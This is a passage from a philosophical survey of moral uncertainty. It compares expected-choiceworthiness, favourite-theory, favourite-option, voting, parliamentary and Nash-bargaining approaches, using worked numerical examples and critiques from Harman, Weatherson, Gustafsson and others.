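MEC also has trouble with theories that leave people free to choose. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's trolley case, MEC requires a person with even a little credence in a demanding view to sacrifice her legs if common-sense morality ranks the sacrifice equal to or above her other option. If common-sense morality ranks it lower, because of her interest in keeping her legs, the verdict depends on her credences and on how much better or worse each theory rates the sacrifice. She is free to do either only if the two options have exactly equal expected choiceworthiness.

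They find this implausible even apart from the example. A person who is almost certain that morality leaves her a choice should usually have one, but under MEC she has one only by coincidence. They add that many deontologists regard this freedom as part of what it is for people to matter in their own right, and they cite Christian Barry and Patrick Tomlin to support the idea that a person loses some of that standing if moral doubt takes away nearly all her freedom.

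MacAskill and Ord discuss a related objection, that MEC demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give away much of their income, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Even people who reject his argument should give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permitted, so MEC may seem to require almost everyone to give. MacAskill and Ord first reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice. If a moral view asks too much of us, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and we have already taken that into account when we apply MEC.

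They also think the argument overlooks that, if there is no moral duty to give, a person has reason to spend the money on herself or her family, so giving it away would be a small mistake. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. It seems wrong to them to refuse to spend that much on a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but much less clearly wrong if the chance is one in a hundred. This suggests that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as high. On those figures, someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's conclusion should give the money, and someone with less than 1 per cent may keep it.

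This shows that MEC doesn't automatically favour the more demanding view. It doesn't answer Kaczmarek and Lloyd's complaint, because the person with low credence is still not free to choose. Unless the totals tie, MEC makes keeping the money her only appropriate option, whereas on common-sense morality giving it away isn't a mistake either. Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that adding self-interest to the calculation misrepresents common-sense morality, which permits people to put themselves first but doesn't require it.

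Their own proposal, Expected Balance of Reasons, builds on the distinction between how strongly reasons require an act and how strongly they justify it. They illustrate this distinction with Daniel Muñoz's theory that people have rights against themselves that they can waive. Your right to your own body justifies keeping your legs out of the trolley's path, but it doesn't require you to, because you can waive the right.

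Averaging the two strengths separately shows the effect most clearly. On their figures, refusing has a justifying strength of 10 and the rescue has a requiring strength of 5. They chose the 10 by supposing that the sacrifice would become a duty if ten people were on the track. Suppose that on the demanding view, refusing has a justifying strength of only ½ and the rescue still has a requiring strength of 5. If p is her credence in the demanding view, the expected justifying strength of refusing is 10(1 − p) + ½p, or 10 − 9.5p. This is at least 5 until p reaches about 53 per cent, so up to that point she may either save the strangers or refuse. Above it, she must save them.

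Barry and Tomlin evaluate sets of options instead of single options. The person at the trolley track must decide whether to treat only the rescue as permissible or both acts. That person can then weigh the wrongful loss of a choice against the risk of permitting something seriously wrong. MEC can't take that loss into account, because it scores each act separately and a lost permission doesn't lower any act's score.

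### Attitudes to risk

As stated, MEC is risk-neutral, so a certain score of 50 is worth as much as an even chance of 100 or 0. MacAskill and Ord would accept a more cautious rule, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, provided it was also the right rule for factual uncertainty.

More caution doesn't always favour the hedging option. On a simple version of the risk-weighted rule, an option with two possible scores is worth the lower score plus some fraction of the gap between them, and a cautious person uses a fraction smaller than the probability of the higher score. Suppose she uses a quarter when the chances are even, and that splitting the drug would leave Anne and Charlotte with 34 units of welfare each. MEC then favours the split over giving everything to Anne by only 51 to 50. The split scores 34 if chimpanzees don't count and 68 if they do,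 so it is worth 42.5 to her. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on both theories, so it is worth 50. She therefore rejects the hedge and gives everything to Anne, which one of her theories ranks best.

She gets the opposite answer, that the split is safer, if she fears serious wrongdoing. Giving everything to Anne falls short of the best available option by 0 or by 50, depending on which theory is true, while the split falls short by 16 or by 32. MacAskill and Ord seem to have this kind of risk in mind when they say that it would be reckless for Susan to give everything to one patient. The two ways of measuring risk always agree for a risk-neutral person. A cautious person has to choose between them, and if she chooses the first, she must compare across theories how good the options are, as well as the gaps between them.

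A further problem arises when the person and her theories have different attitudes to risk. Suppose she is cautious, but both of her theories are neutral about risks to life. She can save 40 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 or nobody. Both theories imply that she should gamble. Now suppose the risk is moral, because one act scores 40 on each theory and another scores 100 on one and 0 on the other. If she follows her own caution and takes the 40, she treats moral risk differently from factual risk, contrary to the argument from analogy. So it seems that she should adopt her theories' attitude to risk, but they may not share one.

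Suppose one theory is neutral about risk and scores each life saved as 1, so the gamble beats the certain rescue by 50 to 40. The other theory is cautious. It scores saving 100 people as 100 and saving 40 as 64, so the certain rescue beats the gamble by 64 to 50. If we give the theories equal credence and average their scores, the certain rescue wins by 52 to 50. That result assumes that saving 100 people has the same value on both theories. If we assume instead that saving 40 people has the same value on both, we must shrink the cautious theory's scores until the certain rescue scores 40 and the gamble 31.25. The gamble then wins by about 40.6 to 40. On both theories, only lives matter, but the theories differ about risk, so their scores cannot match for both 40 and 100 lives.

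In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Nissan-Rozen offers a counterexample to MEC and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningful. MacAskill and Ord never claimed that MEC applies to every pair of theories, so they can treat a single counterexample as a case where their conditions aren't met. But if Nissan-Rozen's explanation is correct, MEC doesn't apply to any pair of theories.

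## The case against combining: follow one theory, or simply do what is right

If nobody can compare how much is at stake on different moral theories, a person in doubt can still choose one theory and follow it. In a 1996 passage that MacAskill and Ord quote, Edward Gracely advised people to work out which theory is most likely to be right and "to act in accord with its dictates". Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more detailed version in 2014. The approach is usually called My Favourite Theory (MFT), which is a disparaging name.

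Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues against MFT, which he once defended, but also explains its appeal. Many people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly, and MFT fits that practice. It also needs no common scale for comparing values across theories. If the pharmacist has 0.6 credence in the duty-based theory, MFT implies that she should keep her promise, and multiplying either column of her table by ten does not change that verdict.

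MFT also seems to rule out verdicts that no theory endorses. A person who follows it always chooses an option permitted by a theory she believes at least as strongly as any other. Under MFT, Susan would never split the vial between Anne and Charlotte.

The simplest version of "follow your favourite theory" has two faults, which Gustafsson and Torpman repaired. The first concerns ties. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is equally torn between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. He could sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday, as the pro-life view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, as the pro-choice view permits. Under the repaired version, he has to stay with the view he acted on first. The second fault arises when a person's favourite theory is indifferent between her options, since she could then order foie gras even though another theory she takes seriously condemns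 it. The repaired version has her consult her second favourite theory, then her third. MacAskill and Ord accept that the repairs work but think they make the view much less elegant.

### Objections from stakes and from counting

The standard objection to MFT is that it ignores how much is at stake. In Gustafsson's version, a person has slightly more credence in theory 1 than in theory 2. One option scores 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and the other scores 4 on both. Under MFT she should choose the first option, even though, compared with the second, it gains her only one unit if theory 1 is true and loses her three if theory 2 is true. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, the first option has an expected score of 3.2 and the second has 4.

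Gustafsson replies that the objection assumes an exchange rate between the two theories' scales, because the one unit is on theory 1's scale and the three units are on theory 2's. If we multiply theory 1's scores by ten, the expected scores become 27.95 and 23.8, and the first option has the higher score. Moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their scores with those of other theories, so the critic has to defend a rate before claiming that more is at stake on theory 2.

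This reply is strongest when the theories have little in common. In MacAskill and Ord's own example of unequal stakes, the two views differ over whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, but they can be the same in every other respect, including how bad each injury is. That makes it less arbitrary to say that the choice matters more on one view than on the other.

MacAskill and Ord think My Favourite Theory (MFT) has a deeper problem, because its verdicts depend on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under MFT, she should kill the one. She then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her 60 per cent equally between them. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so under MFT she should not kill, although she is as confident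 as before that killing would be right.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and Ord answer with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. She doesn't know exactly how much more it matters, so she has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions, which differ only in rare cases, and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. She must choose between an equal distribution of resources and an unequal one with a slightly larger total. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution. But they count as separate theories under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, so utilitarianism is her favourite, and under My Favourite Theory she should choose the unequal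 distribution even though she is 98 per cent sure that utilitarianism is false.

Gustafsson replies that if the complaint is that the unequal distribution is probably wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If the complaint is instead that the 98 versions belong together, he says, then there is a correct way to group theories, and MFT can use it. A critic might claim only that a theory with tiny credence should never settle a choice, but Gustafsson calls this a weaker form of My Favourite Option, with the same problems occurring less often. He also doubts that MFT treats prioritarianism unfairly, because having to pick an arbitrary number is a weakness in a theory.

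The reply about grouping gives no way to decide which theories belong together. Prioritarianism and utilitarianism are both consequentialist, so we could put all 99 theories in one group, and Tracy's favourite "theory" would then favour both distributions. We need a reason to stop at the 98 versions other than their agreement about her choice. The point about arbitrariness is also doubtful, because Tracy may think that there is a correct weight for the worse off and that she hasn't found it.

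### Choosing the option most likely to be permissible

My Favourite Option (MFO) removes the problem of counting. For each option, a person adds up her credence in all the theories that permit it, and chooses the option with the highest total. Dividing a theory into versions does not change these totals. Tracy would choose the equal distribution by 98 per cent to 2.

But a person who follows MFO can end up, after a series of choices, with an option that is worse on every theory than the one she started with. MacAskill and Ord's example is Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three consequentialist theories. Higher numbers are better.

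| Theory and Ursula's credence in it | A | B | C | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1, 33 per cent | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2, 33 per cent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3, 34 per cent | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A and can exchange it for B. Theories 2 and 3 rank B higher, so B is 67 per cent likely to be the permissible choice, and she accepts. She then exchanges B for C, which theories 1 and 2 rank higher, and C for A′, which theories 1 and 3 rank higher. A′ scores 3, 1 and 2 on the three theories, while the A she gave up scored 4, 2 and 3. Someone could repeat the process with further options and leave her with something very bad. Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump or value pump.

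The cause is familiar from voting. A majority can prefer B to A, another majority C to B, and a third A′ to C, even though every voter prefers A to A′. Ursula's credences work like votes. If she had all four options at once, she would choose B, which has a 34 per cent chance of being permissible, while A′ would have no chance of being permissible. MFO's protection against options that are wrong under every theory therefore applies only within a single choice.

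MFT avoids this cycle. If Ursula followed theory 3 throughout, she would exchange A for B and then refuse both C and A′. She could also avoid the loss under MFO if she knew about all three offers in advance. She would see that accepting C leads to A′, which is worse than B on theories 2 and 3, and she would keep B. A defender of MFO can therefore blame this loss on her failure to look ahead.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

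Gustafsson and Torpman counted immunity to value pumps as an advantage of My Favourite Theory (MFT). A person who follows MFT is still open to value pumps if their favourite theory is, but then the fault lies with that theory rather than with MFT. Gustafsson now thinks that MFT has a similar problem, which looking ahead does not solve.

Suppose you have equal credence in two maximizing theories. You know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but you don't know which. Reading it will raise your credence in the theory it supports from 0.5 to 0.5 + e. You will then have to choose between a bold option and a safe one, and their scores will depend on which theory the paper supports.

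| The paper supports | Option | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports becomes your favourite, and on that theory the bold option beats the safe one by 5 to 4. So under MFT you should choose the bold option in both cases.

Now evaluate that plan before you read the paper, first on the assumption that theory 1 is true. The probability that theory 1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × (0.5 + e). Dividing by your present credence in theory 1, which is 0.5, gives the probability that the paper supports theory 1 if theory 1 is true. This is 0.5 + e. The expected score of being bold in both cases is then

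5 × (0.5 + e) + 1 × (0.5 − e) = 3 + 4e

The result is the same if theory 2 is true, because the case is symmetrical. Choosing the safe option both times scores 4 on either theory. So if e is less than a quarter, following your favourite theory at each step has a lower expected score on both theories than choosing the safe option each time. If e is 0.1, following your favourite theory has an expected score of 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe option.

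The argument uses no exchange rate between theories, because each expected score assumes that one theory is true and stays on that theory's scale. Multiplying theory 2's scores by ten would turn its figures into 34 and 40, and the bold plan would still be worse. A defender of MFT therefore can't repeat the earlier reply that the critic has compared things that cannot be compared.

You could also be bold in one case and safe in the other, which makes four plans altogether. With e at 0.1, their expected scores are:

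| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold (MFT) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always safe | 4 | 4 |
| Bold only if the paper supports theory 1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the paper supports theory 2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Neither theory ranks "always bold" best, so refusing to combine theories can also produce a plan that no theory endorses. Neither ranks "always safe" best either, but it is a hedging option, like splitting the vial, and no other plan ranks higher on both theories. Both theories rank "always safe" above "always bold", so choosing "always bold" violates pairwise unanimity. A weighted sum with positive weights and fixed scales never does this. In this case MFT has a worse fault than the one critics find in combining.

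As a defender of MFT can point out, you will only ever face one of the two choices, and you will then choose the option that your favourite theory ranks best. You never carry out the whole plan, so each individual verdict of MFT is still endorsed by a theory. But before reading the paper, you would do better according to both theories by binding yourself to play safe than by leaving yourself free to follow MFT.

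Gustafsson considers the suggestion that you adopt a plan at the start and keep to it. If you apply MFT to whole plans before reading the paper, it excludes "always bold", because neither theory ranks that plan best. He objects that you would then have to ignore new moral evidence when you choose. He also sees no reason why your credences at one early moment should govern everything you do afterwards.

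It may also seem odd that the paper's conclusion affects which options you have. In a second version of the case, a random event independent of that conclusion determines whether the bold option favours theory 1 or theory 2. The bold option scores 7 on the theory it favours and 1 on the other, and the safe option scores 6 on both. Under MFT, you choose the bold option only when it favours the theory you have come to believe more. This plan has an expected score of 5 + 3e on each theory, or 5.3 when e is 0.1, while always choosing the safe option scores 6.

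MFO fails in both versions, because with two theories and two options it always agrees with MFT. Gustafsson shows that three other rules fail for the same reason:

- The Borda rule gives each option points for its place in each theory's ranking and weights the points by credence.
- A second rule stretches or shrinks each theory's scale so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on every theory.
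- Variance normalization instead equalizes how widely each theory's scores are spread around their average.

When there are only two options, all three make the theories' disagreement equally large, so the theory with more credence wins. Gustafsson thinks any rule that avoids comparing stakes will have this problem. Without such comparisons, we know only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so a conscientious person seems to have no alternative to following the more credible one. The Borda rule and the scale-stretching rule avoid this problem if they score whole plans from the starting point, but a person's choice would then depend on options she can no longer reach.

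He still thinks that exchange rates between moral theories are arbitrary, which would make the recommendations of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) partly arbitrary too. But someone who chooses a rate and never changes it will avoid plans that are worse on every theory, so he says MEC might still be the best approach available. The only other possibility he mentions is that rationality requires us to be certain of one moral theory, but that would not help anyone decide which one.

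### Denying that moral doubt changes what we should do

Under MFT and MFO, what a person should do still depends on what she believes about morality. Some philosophers reject this, including Harman (2015), who calls the view that a person's credences in moral claims affect how she should act "uncertaintism". In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman holds that what a person should do usually depends on which moral claims are true and on what she believes about the non-moral facts.

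Harman illustrates the difference with two people who each think there is a 10 per cent chance that they are about to do something terrible. One is a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90 per cent sure that the range is empty, but a cleaner might be behind the targets. Harman agrees that the officer shouldn't shoot. The other is a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to speeches that claim it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and now gives that claim 10 per cent credence.

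Suppose breaking his promise would be a wrong of size 1 if the speaker is mistaken, and teaching her would be a wrong of size 20 if the speaker is right. The expected wrongs are 0.9 and 2, so under MEC he should break the promise. Harman thinks he obviously should teach her. The father knows women are no worse at driving than men, and that he would be treating his daughter differently because she is female. If he refused, she would be right to resent it, even if she knew he was only being careful.

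In other cases, combining leads to the right act. Harman describes a slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90 per cent sure that he should beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, and 10 per cent sure that this is deeply wrong. A defender of hedging can say he should refrain because of the risk. Harman says he should refrain because he knows he would be beating captive people, which is wrong whatever he believes. She suspects that cases like this provide much of the motivation for hedging. The slaveholder's small credence happens to be in a true claim, while the father's is in a false one.

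Her main argument is about blame. A woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to think it is medicine, is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked in the same way, anyone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. But Harman thinks a Mafia member who kills innocent people out of a sincere sense of duty to his "family" clearly deserves blame. He knows that he is killing innocent people, and he cares too little about that. She concludes that moral beliefs don't work in the same way.

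Harman acknowledges that her claim about blame is controversial. Her argument applies only if the "should" of MEC is the kind that determines blame. For MacAskill and Ord, it is a "should" of rationality, and someone can act rationally on his beliefs and still be to blame for what he does. Sepielli (2017) replies in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* that a weaker version of the view still identifies a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. This answers the argument from blame, but if acting rationally doesn't excuse anyone, Susan can't justify splitting the vial merely by showing that it was the rational choice.

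In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden asks why anyone would want an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty. He considers three reasons for having one that depends on factual uncertainty: we often cannot find out the relevant facts, we need guidance we can use, and ignorance of the facts usually excuses us. He doubts that any of these reasons carries over to moral uncertainty. If basic moral truths can be known by reasoning alone, anyone can in principle find them. Someone who wants guidance can think harder. Even if moral ignorance excuses an act, it does not follow that the person ought, in any sense, to have done it. A brutal childhood may partly excuse a violent act, but there is no sense in which the person ought to have committed it.

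Hedden describes this argument as tentative, and its first two steps are weak. The thousandth digit of pi can also be known by reasoning alone, but that doesn't help someone who has to bet on it now. Advice to think harder is no use to Susan either, because she has no time. Hedden says that someone who must act now may simply have to make a decision, but those who defend MEC want to know how she should make it.

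These critics reject splitting the vial because it is wrong under both of Susan's theories. If one of those theories is true, her uncertainty cannot make splitting what she ought to do. On their view, she should give everything to Anne or everything to Charlotte, depending on whether chimpanzees count morally, but nobody can tell her which without answering the question she is unsure about.

### Caring about rightness instead of people

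Another objection is about the motives of people who hedge. Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) compares two cooks. Carla is adding syrup to a cake for a fundraiser and isn't quite sure the bottle is free of arsenic. She should leave the syrup out. Martha prefers steak to tofu and, after studying the arguments, has correctly concluded that eating meat is permissible, although she isn't certain. (Weatherson stipulates that she is right, to isolate the question of risk.) He thinks she may have the steak, even though tofu would be the morally safer choice.

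Carla and Martha would have different motives for playing safe. Carla would leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, given the stipulation, she has no need to. Her only reason for choosing tofu would be a wish to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrongness turns out to be. Weatherson borrows a criticism of this motive from the philosopher Michael Smith, who called it a fetish. Good people care about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children and friends. Someone who rescues a drowning child should do it for the child's sake, and it would be strange to do it only because rescuing children is right.

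Weatherson applies the same reasoning to an example by D. Moller. A medical school dean must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Plan A would save him a little paperwork. Choosing it seems outrageous, but Weatherson thinks this is because we assume the four members know something about the plan's effects that the dean doesn't, which would make the risk an ordinary factual one. Suppose instead that everyone knows exactly what the plan involves, and the four object only because they accept a Kantian theory that the dean rejects. Weatherson thinks their opinion should then make no difference to him. He admits that his general position is not intuitive, but thinks the opposing view is counterintuitive in this case.

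Hedden objects more narrowly, only to wanting guidance about how to hedge. He sees nothing wrong with a person who wants to think further about a moral question, or whose motives change when her moral beliefs do.

Defenders of hedging have challenged every step of this argument. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) denies that hedging has to involve caring about rightness as such, and that caring about it is bad. He adds that a person's motives don't determine whether her moral credences affect what she should do. That last reply seems logically right to me. A doctor who prescribes the safe drug only to impress her colleagues has still prescribed the right drug, despite her poor motive.

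In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks takes the most plausible form of the critics' charge to be that hedging lacks moral worth, meaning that the person deserves no praise for it. For the sake of argument, she accepts a theory that several of the critics find attractive, which says that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She argues that people who are uncertain about morality also have moral reasons suited to their imperfect situation, and that hedging can be a proper response to those reasons. She adds that refusing to hedge because hedging would lack moral worth looks like an excessive concern with one's own moral record, which is close to the fault the critics complain of.

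The charge is stronger against some hedgers than others. As Weatherson describes her, Martha has no concern for the cow. Susan, however, can care about both of her dying patients while doubting how much one of them matters morally. If she splits the vial because she can't bear to risk abandoning either, she is acting out of concern for Anne and Charlotte. Someone who knew only that pressing one button risked doing wrong, but not what the wrong would be, could not have that motive.

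### Doubt about the rule for handling doubt

Anyone who accepts a rule for moral uncertainty can also be uncertain about the rule. Sepielli (2018) counts this among the three most serious worries about uncertaintism, because uncertainty about one rule seems to require another rule, potentially without end.

Suppose Susan has equal credence in the two views about chimpanzees, but 60 per cent credence in MEC and 40 per cent in MFO. She should split the vial under MEC but not under MFO. If she follows the more credible rule, she is applying a version of MFT to rules, and she may doubt MFT too. If she wants to weigh the two rules by what is at stake, she has to compare how serious a mistake is under each, which raises the problem of exchange rates again, this time between rules instead of moral theories.

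Weatherson raises a related difficulty for the simple rule that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose someone is certain of this rule, certain that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost certain that eating meat is permissible too. By the rule, eating meat is wrong for her, and she can work this out if she knows her own beliefs. She should then be certain that eating meat is wrong, which contradicts her near-certainty that it is permissible. The argument doesn't affect MEC if the "should" in MEC is one of rationality, because a person can think that an act is probably permissible and also that it would be irrational to risk it.

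The regress ends if some rule applies to Susan whether or not she believes it. Defenders of MEC can claim that MEC is such a rule, but critics will ask why they don't claim the same of the true moral theory. One answer is that a rule for uncertainty is useful to someone who has more confidence in the rule than in any moral theory. Many people would prescribe the safe drug for Greg without hesitation, even though they could not choose between utilitarianism and a theory of duties.

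The critics also need a point at which an agent's doubt stops mattering. Harman thinks a 10 per cent risk to a cleaner is reason enough for the police officer not to shoot, but the officer might be unsure how much risk is acceptable. Harman can answer that this is a moral question and that the true answer applies to the officer whether she knows it or not. Harman's position is at least consistent, since it treats all moral doubt alike. In defending MEC, MacAskill and Ord set aside uncertainty about which theory of rationality is correct, so they offer no advice there to someone who doubts MEC itself.

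## The view that a combined verdict is a fair compromise between theories

Some philosophers treat a fused verdict under moral uncertainty as a settlement between theories, justified by the procedure that produced it. On this view, the verdict doesn't estimate how choiceworthy an option is. A coalition government may similarly pass a budget that no party in it would have written, and few people think the budget must be a mistake for that reason. If Susan splits the drug between Anne and Charlotte, it is unsurprising that neither of her theories ranks this best, because a settlement usually falls short of each side's first choice.

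*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes a passage in which MacAskill compares moral uncertainty with social choice, the study of how groups reach decisions. A group looks for "the best compromise" between people with competing preferences, and a morally uncertain person looks for one between competing theories. She can hold a vote among the theories if they only rank the options, or model a negotiation between them if they also specify how much better one option is than another.

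### Voting with rankings

MacAskill proposed the Borda rule for theories that only rank options, in a 2016 paper that became the basis of a chapter in the book he wrote with colleagues. An option's score on a theory is the number of available options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options and no ties, the best scores 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. The person multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option. The rule is meant to be fair because the same points are available under every theory, so a theory gains no extra influence if the stakes are enormous according to it.

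MacAskill prefers Borda to other voting rules mainly because it meets a condition he calls Updating Consistency. As he explains in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, becoming more confident in a theory shouldn't make the final ordering worse according to that theory. Few voting rules meet this condition. One that fails is instant run-off voting, which eliminates the option with the least first-place support and transfers that support to the next choice.

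| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A, B, C | 20% | 40% |
| Theory 2 | B, C, A | 36% | 27% |
| Theory 3 | C, B, A | 44% | 33% |

Before the person doubles her confidence in theory 1, A drops out and B beats C by 56 to 44. Afterwards, B drops out and C beats A by 60 to 40. The winner has changed from the option theory 1 ranks second to the one it ranks last. Under Borda, B wins both times.

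The Borda rule has a different weakness, since adding a bad option can change the winner. Suppose the pharmacist has 0.6 credence in the duty-based theory and can only keep her promise or send all the doses to the town. Keeping the promise wins. She then notices that she could also send the doses by a slow courier, which both theories rank just below sending them promptly. Keeping the promise now scores 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, and sending the doses promptly scores 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Under the rule, she should now break her promise, and the only change is the addition of a worse way to break it. It is hard to call a combined verdict fair if it depends on how many worse versions of one option are included.

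Borda also gives compromises little advantage. If the pharmacist's third option is splitting the doses, the two theories rank her options in opposite orders, with the split second in both, so it scores 0 whatever her credences are. It ties with the other options at equal credence and otherwise loses to the option that the more credible theory ranks first.

### A parliament of delegates

A vote can produce more compromise if the voters negotiate first. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and then does what the parliament decides.

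In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Three of her theories are forms of utilitarianism. One counts only the welfare of humans, another counts that of all vertebrates, and the third counts that of all animals, including clams. The fourth theory forbids eating pork.

| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
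|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry.

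Newberry and Ord suggest a procedure called proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates can make deals, propose new options or trade a vote on this question for a vote on another. Because an option with only 10 per cent of the votes still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a majority has a reason to offer concessions to small minorities. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This is meant to preserve the incentive to compromise without the risk that an option almost nobody supports will win.

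They expect the curry to win because no delegates strongly object to it, whereas most oppose the pie and the Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine. Two of the four theories permit the curry, so some theories do endorse this verdict, although Kira has 70 per cent credence in theories that say it is wrong.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example is too thin for a formal verdict, and the curry looks less likely to win once we ask who would vote for it. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its 40 delegates would do better in any lottery that gave another dish a chance. They would vote for the curry only in return for a concession on some other question. Suppose there is no deal, and the pie gets 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 10. The 20 No Pork delegates find the linguine and the curry equally acceptable, and they think it makes no difference which they choose,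 since the pie will have a 40 per cent chance either way. But if they vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes, and if they vote for the curry, the pie wins by 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. Because they don't know how the votes will be counted, they could bring about the only result they consider forbidden. Misleading the participants about the procedure is awkward for a view on which the procedure justifies the verdict.

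Newberry and Ord also point out that the rival rules correspond to parliaments with different constitutions. My Favourite Theory gives all the power to the largest party. My Favourite Option lets delegates approve as many options as they like but forbids deals. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) has delegates score each option and adds up the scores. Anyone who defends the curry because a parliament chose it must therefore also defend that parliament's rules. Newberry and Ord admit that specifying the best rules may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

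An early experiment shows how much depends on those rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple software agents on versions of the trolley problem. Each theory controlled a voter with a fixed number of votes, which the program scaled by the credence in that theory. In one version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group of X people.

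| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Each voter learned to spend its whole budget on its favourite option, so the theory with more credence won and the agent almost never switched, even when X was large and switching looked like a good compromise. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voters without telling them which opponent they faced, the agent sometimes did switch. This gives some support to Newberry and Ord's idea of keeping delegates ignorant. Under a second method, which computed the votes directly from the theories' scores after putting them on a similar scale, the agent readily switched. This method had a weakness similar to Borda's, because adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory favoured changed what the agent did in the ordinary trolley problem.

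These agents operated in tiny grid worlds with hand-written moral scores and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried similar rules on language models. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a project in which Bakker and colleagues trained a system to rank statements by how well they would win agreement among people with different views. The team tried three rules for combining people's preferences and found little difference between them. Human users can now also use a moral parliament, the Moral Parliament Tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its guide, *Metanormative Methods*, treats voting and bargaining as separate methods.

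### Bargaining over amounts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and keep the negotiation. They use a rule from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Each theory supplies amounts on an interval scale, based on its own judgements about gambles. The rule also needs a disagreement point, which represents what each theory would get if there were no agreement. An option's gain on a theory is its score minus the theory's score for the disagreement point. If p is the person's credence in theory 1, she chooses the option with the largest Nash product:

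Nash product = (gain on theory 1)^p × (gain on theory 2)^(1 − p)

At equal credence, simply multiplying the two gains gives the same winner. Options that leave either theory below the disagreement point are excluded.

Nash justified the equal version with four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues set out. No available option should be better than the chosen one for one side and at least as good for the other. Bargainers in identical positions should do equally well. Multiplying one side's scores by a positive number shouldn't change the result, and neither should removing an option that would have lost. If the bargainers can use lotteries, only Nash's rule meets all four conditions.

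The condition about multiplying scores deals with the pharmacist's exchange-rate problem. If the disagreement point is 0 on each theory, splitting the doses has a Nash product of 70 × 80 = 5,600, and each of the other options has a product of 0. Multiplying the duty column by ten gave keeping the promise the highest average, but it multiplies every Nash product by ten, so splitting the doses still wins.

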